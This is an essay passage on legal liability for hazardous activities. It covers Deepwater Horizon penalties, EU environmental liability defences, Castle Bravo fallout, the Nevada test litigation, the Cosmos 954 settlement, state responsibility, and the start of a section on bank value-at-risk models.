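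Judge Carl Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana described the next two hours in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Phase One Trial* (2014). The first anomaly appeared in the well's data just after 9 p.m., and the Transocean crew failed to shut the well in time. The first explosion came at 9:49. Eleven men died and at least seventeen others were injured. The rig burned until it sank on 22 April, breaking the pipe that connected it to the seabed, and oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days.

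The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, was the last barrier against a spill. The explosions should have triggered it automatically. Barbier found that its shearing blades would have sealed the well if the automatic system had worked, and that the system failed because it was improperly maintained. He dismissed the claims against the manufacturer. BP and Transocean had installed the preventer and meant it to work, but whoever relies on a safety barrier also has to maintain it.

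Estimates of the spill vary. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* gives about 4.1 million barrels. Barbier later found that 4 million barrels had left the reservoir and that ships had collected 810,000 of them, leaving 3.19 million in the sea. On his figures, the well released an average of about 46,000 barrels a day. BP's own plan had included a worst case more than three times as high, so BP could not argue that it had never imagined such a flow.

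According to Moritis (2011), in *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, the national commission traced the immediate causes to management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (University of Alaska Anchorage, 2011) summarises the engineering mistakes that the commission listed, which included a flawed cement design. Barbier agreed that the cement was unstable but decided that this had not caused the blowout.

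### Who pays under the Oil Pollution Act

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The Act defines in advance the "responsible party" who must pay for a spill. For a ship, this is the owner or operator. For an offshore well, it is whoever holds the lease or permit for the area, which at Macondo meant BP and its two minority partners, Anadarko and MOEX.

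Victims therefore don't have to find out whose mistake caused a spill before they can claim. A fisherman who has lost a season's catch sends his claim to the responsible party. If it refuses, or hasn't settled within 90 days, he can sue or apply to a federal trust fund financed largely by a tax on oil. The responsible party must pay for removing the oil and for losses that include harm to natural resources, damaged property, lost earnings and lost tax revenue. The fisherman can claim even though he owns none of the polluted sea, whereas the Rylands rule would protect only people with an interest in damaged land.

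The responsible party avoids liability only if it proves that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war or an act of a third party. Care matters only to the third-party defence, which also requires the responsible party to show that it took due care and guarded against what others might foreseeably do. Employees, agents and contractors do not count as third parties, so BP could not use this defence by blaming Transocean or Halliburton. An operator that took every proper precaution would still be liable for a spill unless one of these defences applied.

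However, the responsible party might not have to pay for everything. In 2010 the Act capped its liability for damages from an offshore well at $75 million, but didn't limit its liability for the cost of removing the oil. (The government has since raised the cap to more than $130 million to adjust for inflation.) The cap doesn't apply if the responsible party or its contractors caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety, construction or operating regulations. The responsible party also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up.

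So care is no defence to liability under the Act, but it can greatly reduce what a company has to pay. BP eventually agreed to pay about $14 billion for damage to natural resources and for the losses of state and local governments. The cap would have been about half of 1% of that. A careful company that had complied with every regulation and caused the same spill could have left the rest of the $14 billion to the victims and to the trust fund, which at the time could spend at most $1 billion on any one incident. The usual argument for such a cap is that companies can insure against a known maximum, so smaller companies can afford to drill too. But the cap also means that fishermen and taxpayers bear part of the risk of drilling.

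The liability cap made no difference at Macondo because BP waived it in 2010, and Judge Barbier's later finding of gross negligence would have removed it anyway. BP also set aside $20 billion for claims in 2010, under pressure from the White House.

### How BP's conduct affected the penalty

The federal government also sought civil penalties under a different statute, the Clean Water Act. The maximum penalty is

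barrels spilled × rate per barrel

and at the time of the spill the rate was $1,100, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. BP and the government therefore fought hard over what "gross negligence" means. BP argued that it requires a state of mind close to recklessness. Barbier disagreed, and held that an extreme departure from the care the situation called for is enough.

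He also found that BP had been reckless. He based much of this finding on a telephone call at 8:52 that evening between Donald Vidrine, one of BP's two supervisors on the rig, and Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston. Vidrine described the test, and Hafle pointed out that pressure in the drill pipe with none in the other line was inconsistent with a successful test. Neither man stopped the work. The commission had thought that consultation might have prevented the disaster, and complained that nobody had asked a knowledgeable BP engineer who was visiting the rig about the readings (Claims Journal, 2011). The call makes BP's position worse because carrying on after noticing a warning is harder to excuse than missing it.

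*Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Phase Two Trial* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015) restates that Barbier had assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found only ordinary negligence by the two contractors.

After Barbier's 2014 ruling, JD Supra, a legal news site, put BP's maximum penalty at $18 billion. His lower figure for the volume of oil, 3.19 million barrels, reduced the maximum to about $13.7 billion at $4,300 a barrel. Without gross negligence, it would have been about $3.5 billion. In 2016 he approved a settlement in which BP agreed to pay up to $20.8 billion to the federal government, five states and local governments. That total included a civil penalty of $5.5 billion, more than a court could have imposed for ordinary negligence.

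The other companies' penalties make the effect of conduct clearer:

| Company | Conduct | Civil penalty | Penalty per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Gross negligence and wilful misconduct | $5.5 billion | about $1,720 |
| Transocean | Ordinary negligence | $1 billion | about $310 |
| Anadarko | No fault | $159.5 million | $50 |

BP and Transocean settled, Transocean before the trial, so Anadarko's penalty was the only one a judge decided. Anadarko had owned a quarter of the well and played no part in running it. It still had to pay, because the Clean Water Act penalises the owner of a leaking well whether or not it was careless, but it paid about 3% of BP's rate for the same oil.

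Compensation depended on how much harm the oil did. An oiled marsh costs the same to restore whether the operator was reckless or unlucky. The penalty depended on both conduct and the amount spilled, because conduct determined the rate charged for each barrel. If BP had capped the well after a week, its handling of the pressure test would have been just as bad, but its maximum penalty would have been less than a tenth as large.

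The companies could also shift compensation between themselves by contract, but not punishment. BP had promised to cover Transocean's liability for oil that escaped below the surface. In 2012 Barbier ruled that BP had to keep this promise for compensation, even if Transocean was later found grossly negligent, but not for punitive damages or Clean Water Act penalties.

BP avoided punitive damages because of a rule about when employees' conduct counts as the company's. Maritime law normally allows punitive damages for reckless conduct. But under the precedents that bound Barbier, he could impose them on a company for its employees' recklessness only if the misconduct came from company policy or from someone senior enough to make policy. The decisions on the rig counted as BP's own for the civil penalty but not for punitive damages.

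BP also pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4 billion. Eleven of the charges were felony counts over the deaths, and none of those eleven required proof that anyone had meant harm. Another charge was for obstructing Congress by understating the flow of oil. Prosecutors had less success against individuals, and nobody went to prison.

Permission to drill depended on yet another set of facts. In May 2010 the government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf for six months, including by companies that had nothing to do with Macondo. A federal judge blocked the order in June because the government had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others an immediate danger. The government issued a new order in July and lifted it in October. According to the US Department of the Interior's *Interior Approves First Gulf of Mexico Deepwater Exploration Plan*, from August the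 regulator would prepare environmental assessments for new deepwater plans instead of relying on categorical exclusions. BP was drilling in the Gulf again within a couple of years, before Barbier criticized its conduct.

### The polluter-pays principle

The Oil Pollution Act largely follows the polluter-pays principle, which holds that whoever causes pollution should bear its costs. When the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the principle in 1972, it meant only that companies should pay, without subsidies, for the pollution controls their governments required. The organisation extended the principle to accidents in 1989. The European treaties have included the principle since 1987.

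The principle allocates costs without assigning blame. If the price of oil does not include the expected cost of spills, people will buy too much oil and companies will do too little to prevent spills. A second argument, close to the one Justice Blackburn gave for the reservoir, is that the operator should in fairness pay because it chose the activity and profits from it, while the neighbours did neither. Neither argument depends on whether the operator expected a spill.

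But the polluter-pays principle does not settle who the polluter is or which costs it must pay. At Macondo, the polluter could have been the leaseholder, the owner of the rig or the company that pumped the cement. The regulator that approved the plan with little scrutiny arguably contributed too. A cap on liability is hard to reconcile with the principle unless the industry as a whole pays the remainder, as it partly does through the tax on oil.

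### Two European defences for careful operators

The European Union based its 2004 Environmental Liability Directive on the polluter-pays principle. The Directive covers damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. Public authorities enforce it, and it gives private victims no right to compensation. For listed activities, such as handling dangerous chemicals or managing waste, the operator must prevent and repair damage whether or not it was at fault. For other activities, the operator is liable only if it was at fault, and only for damage to protected species and habitats.

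Article 8(4) lets member states make exceptions for careful operators. A state may excuse the operator from the cost of remediation if the operator proves that it was not at fault and also proves one of two things:

- that the state had expressly authorised the emission or event that caused the damage, and the operator kept fully to the conditions (the permit defence)
- that, according to scientific and technical knowledge at the time, the emission or activity was not considered likely to cause environmental damage (the state-of-knowledge defence)

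Neither defence covers the cost of preventing damage that is about to happen.

The permit defence covers only what the permit authorises. It would protect a factory that killed a colony of protected mussels by discharging exactly as much waste water as its permit allowed. If the acid company had a permit to store acid, it could not use the defence when its tank split, because the permit would not authorise a leak. BP's approval would not have qualified either, because the regulator had approved the drilling but not the release of 3 million barrels of oil into the sea.

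The argument for the defence is that the authority weighed the discharge, decided that the public could tolerate it and set the limits. If the limits were too loose, the authority made the mistake. Companies that obey the rules should be able to plan on not having to pay later for discharges the rules allowed.

But if the factory doesn't pay for the mussels, taxpayers will have to, and they have even less to do with the discharge. The defence also removes a reason to do better than the permit requires. If the factory could prevent $50,000 of damage by spending $10,000 a year to halve its discharge, it should, but it saves nothing by doing so if the permit protects it from liability, unless a court is willing to call compliance with the permit careless.

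Another objection is that a regulator often knows only what the applicant tells it. At Macondo, BP predicted that it could contain a spill, and the regulator accepted the prediction and gave its approval. If approval excused an operator from paying, an optimistic prediction could become a legal defence merely because an official had failed to challenge it. Requiring the operator to prove it was not at fault reduces this danger, but fault is hard to judge when the only detailed risk assessment is the operator's own. I would therefore trust a permit more as evidence of care when the authority has tested the operator's claims for itself.

 

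In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state may not automatically exclude damage covered by a permit from what counts as environmental damage. Gert Folk, who had fishing rights on an Austrian river, had complained that a hydroelectric plant upstream made the water level rise and fall so fast that it stranded and killed fish. The plant had a permit, and Austrian law did not treat damage covered by such a permit as environmental damage.

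The tannery in Cambridge Water is a good example of the state-of-knowledge defence. Before 1976 nobody expected spilled solvent to ruin a borehole more than a mile away. Supporters of the defence argue that liability cannot make an operator guard against a danger that no one has recognised, and that insurers cannot set a price for it. (EU product liability law has a similar defence for manufacturers.)

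Opponents reply that liability can still encourage operators to look for unknown dangers, or to use less of a substance that nobody has studied. The defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the operator knew, so a company cannot benefit from failing to read the literature. But if almost nobody else studies a company's process, scientific knowledge of it may be little more than what the company has chosen to find out.

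The wording of the defence could also be read much more broadly. Taken literally, an activity "not considered likely" to cause damage could include any well-run oil well, since experts thought a blowout at any particular well improbable. The Directive's preamble points to a narrower reading, under which the defence applies only where the potential for damage could not have been known. The narrower reading makes more sense because serious accidents are nearly always unlikely beforehand. The literal reading would therefore excuse almost every operator that had not been careless, and strict liability would add little to liability for negligence. On the narrower reading, BP would have had no defence even if it had been careful, because it was well known that wells can blow out and that oil harms the sea.

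Spain adopted both defences, France adopted only the one based on scientific knowledge, and several other member states adopted neither. A careful operator may therefore have to pay to restore a river in one country but not in another.

The EU tightened its rules for offshore drilling in 2013 in response to Deepwater Horizon. It extended the Directive's protection of water to member states' marine waters and made offshore licence holders financially liable for environmental damage, including damage from work others do on their behalf.

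When the European Commission reviewed the Directive in 2016, it found that states had reported about 1,245 cases of environmental damage between 2007 and 2013. Hungary and Poland accounted for more than 86% of them, and eleven states had reported none. The Commission thought the Directive was worth keeping but unevenly applied. In 2017 the European Parliament called for both defences to be abolished. Amendments in 2019 required the Commission to publish a new evaluation by April 2023 and every five years after that, but left Article 8(4) unchanged.

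## State responsibility for a nuclear test and a fallen satellite

A government could sue BP, fine it and stop it drilling. When a state runs the hazardous activity, victims must claim from the same government that approved it or persuade their own government to take up the matter. States have often paid something eventually, but they have seldom admitted a legal obligation to do so.

### Castle Bravo

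On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers expected a yield of five or six megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The designers had misjudged the fuel, a lithium compound. About 40% of its lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's very fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, and each split released tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than they had expected.

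Within five hours radioactive ash was falling on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Many of the people there vomited, developed skin burns and lost hair. Ships took them off two days after the explosion, and collected the people of Utirik, farther east, a day later. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, an official history of the test, count about 665 overexposed islanders in all. The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the area that the United States had closed to shipping. All of them got radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. (American officials disputed that radiation had killed him.)

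Brookings blames the contamination on the miscalculated yield, but Kunkle and Ristvet disagree. Two weeks beforehand, the bomb's designers at Los Alamos told the task force running the test that the yield could reach 15 megatons, a figure "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force's policy was to base its precautions to protect people on the maximum yield.

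In forecasting the fallout, the planners thought that a bomb this powerful would carry much of its debris into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was no longer dangerous. They therefore expected local fallout to come from a column of debris 15 miles wide. Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles and dropped coarse, radioactive coral on islands that the forecast had shown as safe. Eight weeks later, a 7-megaton bomb produced a cloud that was 45 miles across after ten minutes and still growing. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude from this that Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at its expected yield. They worked for Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency, so they might have been inclined to defend the test, but this conclusion counts against the planners.

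The planners had tried to be cautious. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout instead of the usual six, for smaller particles than before and for a wider spread downwind. They also rejected a proposal, based on the expectation that the stratosphere would trap the debris, to relax the rules on wind direction. But they had little evidence of how large the hazard was. After a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, survey teams could account for only about 5% of the debris. In 1953 one scientist reported that some of it might have fallen from the top of the cloud, but the task force regarded this as more an academic question than a safety problem.

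It is hard to call that reasonable care. The task force did not move the people of Rongelap in 1954, although the US Navy had temporarily moved them in 1946 as a precaution before testing bombs with less than one six-hundredth of Bravo's power. In the Hand formula, the burden of moving people (B) was small, because fewer than 250 were living on Rongelap, its neighbour Ailingnae and Utirik, and the task force had ships. The possible loss (L) was very large, and nobody could be confident that its probability (P) was close to zero after losing track of 95% of the debris from the last such explosion.

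The task force had also given up one way of reducing P. It fired four of the six bombs in the series from barges, partly because an explosion over deep water throws up less solid debris, but it put Bravo on the reef because the scientists needed land for their instruments. This may have been the right choice for an experiment, but it increased the danger to the islanders.

Afterwards Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the bombs, told the press that the wind had "failed to follow the predictions". The important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, well within the normal error. The task force's weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad. Their complaint was fair, because an operator that knows how far off its forecasts can be has to allow for that error.

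### The chance that the analysis is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Bravo to illustrate a general problem with safety estimates. An expert's risk calculation gives the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall probability, which takes into account the chance that the argument is flawed and can be much higher.

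Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The vertical bar means "given that". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00010099

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the report. The acid company's doubt about its water test was an example of the same problem. That doubt only doubled the company's estimate, because the estimate was 1 in 1,000 to begin with. The smaller the claimed risk, the more the possibility of a mistake matters.

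In this example 99% of the risk comes from the second term. If the experts refine their calculation until their estimate is 1 in a billion, the total hardly changes. A second, independent argument for safety would help much more. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 2 in a million. But two teams that have learned the same theory of the stratosphere may make the same mistake, so their arguments may not be independent.

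Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. The underlying theory may be false, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity helps heat it. The model may leave out something important. Or the calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. They count Bravo as a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the relevant theory but left out what lithium-7 would do.

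The fallout forecast is probably a better example, since the islanders' safety depended on it. The planners allowed for extra hours, smaller particles and wider angles, but they applied all these margins within a model that described the cloud incorrectly. Ord and colleagues argue that conservative estimates are not enough, and that experts need estimates that still hold if the theory, model or calculation is wrong.

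A 1% chance of a flawed analysis is not outlandish. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. (Those were biomedical papers, and physicists may make fewer mistakes, but many flawed papers never deserve retraction.)

When the estimated risk is moderate, a flaw in the analysis could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. When the estimate is 1 in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove beyond all doubt that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to be disastrous, so the two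 tiny risks cancel out.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk of disaster if the analysis is flawed. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total in the example would be only about 2 in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that we often have very little idea what this number should be. Their discussion of particle accelerators shows the difficulty. Physicists had put the risk that an American collider would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. After it had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored the fact that nobody would be left to observe a destroyed planet. Correcting this made the estimated risk even smaller, so the physicists' conclusion held despite the flaw in their argument.

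Bravo was different because nobody doubted that the bomb would produce an enormous amount of radioactive debris, which obviously might land on people if the forecast of its path was wrong. The argument is strongest in cases like this, where the hazard is certain and only the containment or the forecast is in doubt.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Few judges could check the physics behind such a number, but a judge can see that the argument is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, and can ask who has looked for one.

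### What the United States paid in the Pacific

On 4 January 1955, ten months after Bravo, the United States gave Japan $2 million for the injuries and damage the tests had caused. It offered the money *ex gratia*, as a favour, and "without reference to the question of legal liability". The Japanese Foreign Ministry privately thought the United States was legally liable and suggested leaving those words out, but the American embassy regarded them as essential. About three quarters of the money went to the tuna industry, which had lost sales because people were afraid of radioactive fish. The crew of the *Lucky Dragon* received about $5,500 each on average.

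A payment of this kind compensates some of the victims but leaves open whether the payer had to compensate anyone. The wording mattered because the United States planned to continue testing, and accepting liability for Bravo would have made the next claim much harder to refuse.

The Marshallese had no government of their own to negotiate for them. The United States administered their islands on behalf of the United Nations, so the state that exposed them to fallout was also responsible for protecting them. In April 1954 they petitioned the UN to have the tests stopped or, failing that, made safer. The tests continued until 1958. All the other bombs in Bravo's series that exploded at Bikini also left measurable contamination on Rongelap.

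When the Marshall Islands became self-governing in free association with the United States in 1986, they received $150 million as part of a "full and final settlement" of all legal claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*. Under the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Section 177 Agreement*, the money went into an investment fund that was supposed to pay out at least $18 million a year. That is 12% of $150 million a year, so the settlement also depended on an optimistic forecast.

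The agreement also created the Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide what the victims should receive. The tribunal presumed that the tests had caused certain illnesses, so people who had them did not need to prove the cause. Briscoe (2025) reports that the tribunal awarded more than $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, and that the fund was empty by 2009. The whole $150 million would have covered about 6% of those awards. The tribunal decided that the people of Bikini alone were due $563,315,500, nearly four times the original fund. The NZ Herald reported that when the tribunal made an award to the people of Utirik, it had already run out of money to pay them.

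The United States maintains that it has paid in full. According to the Congressional Research Service, it spent more than $500 million on compensation and related help in the Marshall Islands between 1954 and 2004. The agreement let the islands ask Congress for more if new circumstances made the settlement manifestly inadequate. They asked in 2000, but Congress did not grant the request. The people of Bikini sued for the rest of their award, and American courts dismissed the case because the settlement barred such claims. The tribunal could decide how much harm the tests had done without proof of fault, but it could not make the United States pay for it.

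### The Nevada tests and government immunity

Between 1951 and 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission also exploded more than a hundred nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada, and fallout drifted over ranches and small towns. Nearly 1,200 people later sued the government over about 500 deaths and injuries.

The trial judge, Bruce Jenkins, heard 24 sample claims and in 1984 held the government liable on nine, because its staff had failed to measure people's exposure properly or to warn them adequately. For example, they had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". A private company that behaved like this would probably have had to pay damages.

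In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed all nine judgments. Americans can sue their government for negligence only because a 1946 statute allows it. The statute excludes "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve a choice of policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Congress had told the Commission to protect public health but left it to decide how. The court therefore held that the Commission's safety plans were immune, whether or not they were negligent. The judges said the victims' whole case was that the government could have made better plans, and they thought this was "probably correct".

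The immunity is meant to keep judges from second-guessing political decisions, such as how to balance the health of people in Utah against the arms race with the Soviet Union. That is a sensible reason to keep a judge from deciding whether the country should test bombs, but a much weaker reason to keep a judge from considering whether somebody should have tested the milk.

The rule also gives government agencies a reason to avoid setting specific safety procedures. The government might have been liable if staff had ignored such a procedure, but the Tenth Circuit noted that nobody had shown this. An agency that orders its staff to take a reading in every town could therefore be liable if they miss one. It would be safer from lawsuits if it told them to use their judgment, though the people downwind may be in more danger. Judge McKay agreed that precedent required the result, but complained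 that the old rule that the king can do no wrong still applied to nearly everything important the federal government did.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. The Act included an apology to the victims on behalf of the nation and originally offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and then developed certain cancers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, they only have to show that they were in an affected area for long enough and were later diagnosed with one of the listed diseases, not that fallout caused their illness.

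The statute solves a problem that would have defeated many claims even without government immunity. Suppose that 40 people in a town would normally have developed a certain cancer, and that fallout raised the number to 50. Each patient has a 20% chance of being one of the ten whom the tests made ill, so a court that requires proof that fallout more likely than not caused the cancer would reject all 50 claims. The statute pays all 50. Paying 40 people whom the tests did not harm seems better than leaving the other ten without compensation if the operator made it impossible to tell them apart.

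The program expired in 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* (Kimball, 2025) reports that the Senate passed the law by 51 votes to 50. Downwinders now receive $100,000. The law also covers people in New Mexico, the site of the first atomic test in 1945, and people who lived near certain sites contaminated with waste from the wartime bomb project.

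Claims must arrive by 31 December 2027. Stone (2025) criticises this deadline because cancers can take decades to appear and survivors are left wondering again whether Congress will renew the program. Rep. Moylan of Guam is promoting a bill to widen eligibility, arguing that the current law still leaves out some exposed communities (Office of Rep. Moylan, 2026). Unlike a debt, this kind of payment depends on a statute that Congress can allow to lapse.

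### A reactor designed to burn up

In September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite that carried a small nuclear reactor. On 24 January 1978 it fell out of orbit and broke up over northern Canada.

According to Canada's statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet ambassador said the same day that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed when it re-entered the atmosphere. He said that if any parts did reach the ground, there should be no sizeable hazard, only "insignificant local pollution". Debris came down in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill.

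The Soviet prediction did not affect whether Canada was owed payment. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, which both countries had joined, a state that launches a space object is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the surface of the Earth. The launching state can reduce or avoid this liability only if it proves that the claimant, or someone the claimant represents, caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose, and it loses even that defence if it was breaking international law. Canada therefore did not need to find out what had gone wrong inside a Soviet military satellite.

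The Convention has a different rule for collisions in space, where a state has to pay only if it was at fault. The usual explanation is that everyone who operates in orbit has accepted some of its dangers, whereas people on the ground, such as a trapper in the Northwest Territories, have not.

Even absolute liability requires damage, and it was not obvious that the satellite had caused any. Nobody was hurt, and most of the debris fell on almost empty land. The Convention covers death, injury, harm to health and damage to property. Canada argued that scattering radioactive debris over land and making it unfit for use was damage to property. It also argued that it had a duty to limit the harm, so the Soviet Union should pay for the search and clean-up.

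These operations cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as regular salaries. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent. The settlement contains no admission of liability and doesn't mention the Convention.

*The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* takes this as evidence that states have never really used the Convention. But most ordinary lawsuits also end in settlements, and the amount partly depends on what a court would probably award. The Soviet Union might have paid less, or nothing, if Canada had needed to prove that the reactor's designers were careless.

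Canada had also argued that the satellite violated its sovereignty by entering its airspace, whether or not it did any damage. *After the Fall* objects that this claim would have been incompatible with the Convention even if general international law had supported it. This seems right, because the Convention's definition of damage would have little purpose if states had to pay for harmless trespass.

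The most blameworthy part of the Soviet Union's conduct was probably its failure to warn Canada that a satellite with a reactor on board was about to come down, and the weeks it took to give useful answers about what the searchers might find. An operator may honestly believe that its reactor will burn up, but warning people in case it doesn't takes very little effort.

The Soviet Union stopped launching these reactors for about two years, then resumed with a core designed to break up more completely. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles on nuclear power in space, under which operators should move reactors from low orbits to much higher ones after use.

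### Whose act it was

Most hazardous activities have no equivalent of the Liability Convention. There are treaties on nuclear power stations, but they don't apply to bomb tests. When no such treaty covers the harm, a victim's government has to rely on the general rules of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set these out in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly treat them as a guide to existing law.

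A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. The conduct of soldiers, ministries and other state bodies is always attributable to the state, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The conduct of private people usually is not, unless they act on the state's instructions, under its direction or control, or with government powers it gave them. Bravo was therefore an act of the United States, but BP's blowout was not, although an American regulator had approved the well. Space is an exception because a 1967 treaty also makes states responsible for what their private companies do there.

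The Articles do not generally require proof that a state meant to do harm or was careless. Whether fault matters depends on the obligation the state has broken. The Articles allow a defence of *force majeure* when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply. But a state can't use this defence if its own conduct brought about the situation or if it accepted the risk. The United States could not have blamed Bravo's fallout on the wind under this rule, because nothing forced it to explode the bomb that morning and it knew how accurate its forecasts were.

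A state that has broken an obligation must end any continuing breach and make full reparation for the injury. It does not have to pay punitive damages. The Commission considered including "international crimes" of states in the Articles but decided against it. States are therefore much better protected from punishment than companies.

### How hard a state must try

The main obligation in cases of cross-border harm is due diligence. States must make proper efforts to prevent the harm, but they do not have to guarantee that none will occur. In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed that all states have a customary duty to use the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state can break this duty even if no treaty mentions the particular danger. The opinion is not binding, but it carries considerable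 authority.

According to the Court, due diligence includes making and enforcing suitable rules, finding and using the best available science, and assessing an activity's risks beforehand. States must also notify and consult others that an activity may seriously affect. The standard depends on the state's resources and the seriousness of the danger. For climate change, the Court called it "stringent". It also said that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to put off precautions, so a state can't excuse itself by saying experts had not yet proved the danger.

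The duty also indirectly covers private operators. A state's failure to regulate a company counts as the state's own act, though the company's emissions do not. If the Gulf spill had ruined Mexico's beaches, Mexico could have argued that the United States had approved a deepwater well without studying what a spill might do, but it could not simply have attributed BP's mistakes to the United States.

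Due diligence treats predicted safety much as negligence does. A state can defend itself by showing that it carefully assessed the risk and took the precautions that the assessment showed were needed. As in the Hand formula, unlikely disasters count too. Another set of articles that the Commission adopted in 2001, on preventing cross-border harm, covers activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of causing significant harm.

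Both Bravo and Cosmos 954 seem to fall short of this standard. However, much of the standard developed later, and Bravo's worst effects were on islands that the United States administered. The Bravo planners assessed the risk, but they relied on a theory that their own survey had failed to confirm, and they left people downwind whom they could have moved. The Soviet Union didn't notify Canada before the satellite's reactor landed there.

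Suppose, however, that a state licenses a chemical plant near its border, independently checks the company's safety case and inspects the plant every year. A tank still bursts and poisons a river in the neighbouring country. The state has met its obligation, so it owes nothing, and the people who live along the river bear the residual risk.

The Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss deal with this case. They define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity at the time of the accident. States should make the operator, or another suitable person, liable for cross-border damage, and this liability "should not require proof of fault". They should also require operators to have insurance or other financial security, and set up industry-wide funds where appropriate. If these measures aren't enough, the state where the accident began should ensure that more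 money is available.

The last of these would have helped the people of Bikini most if it had applied to them, since they had an award and nobody to pay it. Governments also have most reason to resist it, because it could make taxpayers cover the unpaid debts of a private company. The principles set out only what states "should" do. The General Assembly commended them to governments in 2006, but no treaty has made them binding, so what the people along the river receive still depends mostly on national law.

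## Failed bank risk models and Knight Capital's trading error

Reservoirs burst and reactors fall out of orbit so rarely that nobody can check one operator's predictions against a long record. Banks gain or lose money on their trading every day, so their supervisors can compare hundreds of predictions with what happened. Even so, supervisors have trouble telling a bad prediction from bad luck.

### Value at risk

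A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies needs to know how much it could lose if prices move against it. The standard measure is value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only a small fraction of days, such as 1%. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

A bank can estimate this by calculating what the positions it holds tonight would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. The value at risk is the loss exceeded on only five of those days. This method assumes that tomorrow will resemble the past two years.

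Value at risk is a kind of predicted safety, but it doesn't measure how bad the worst 1% of days will be. Two banks can both have a value at risk of $10 million even though one would lose $11 million on one of those days and the other $1 billion.

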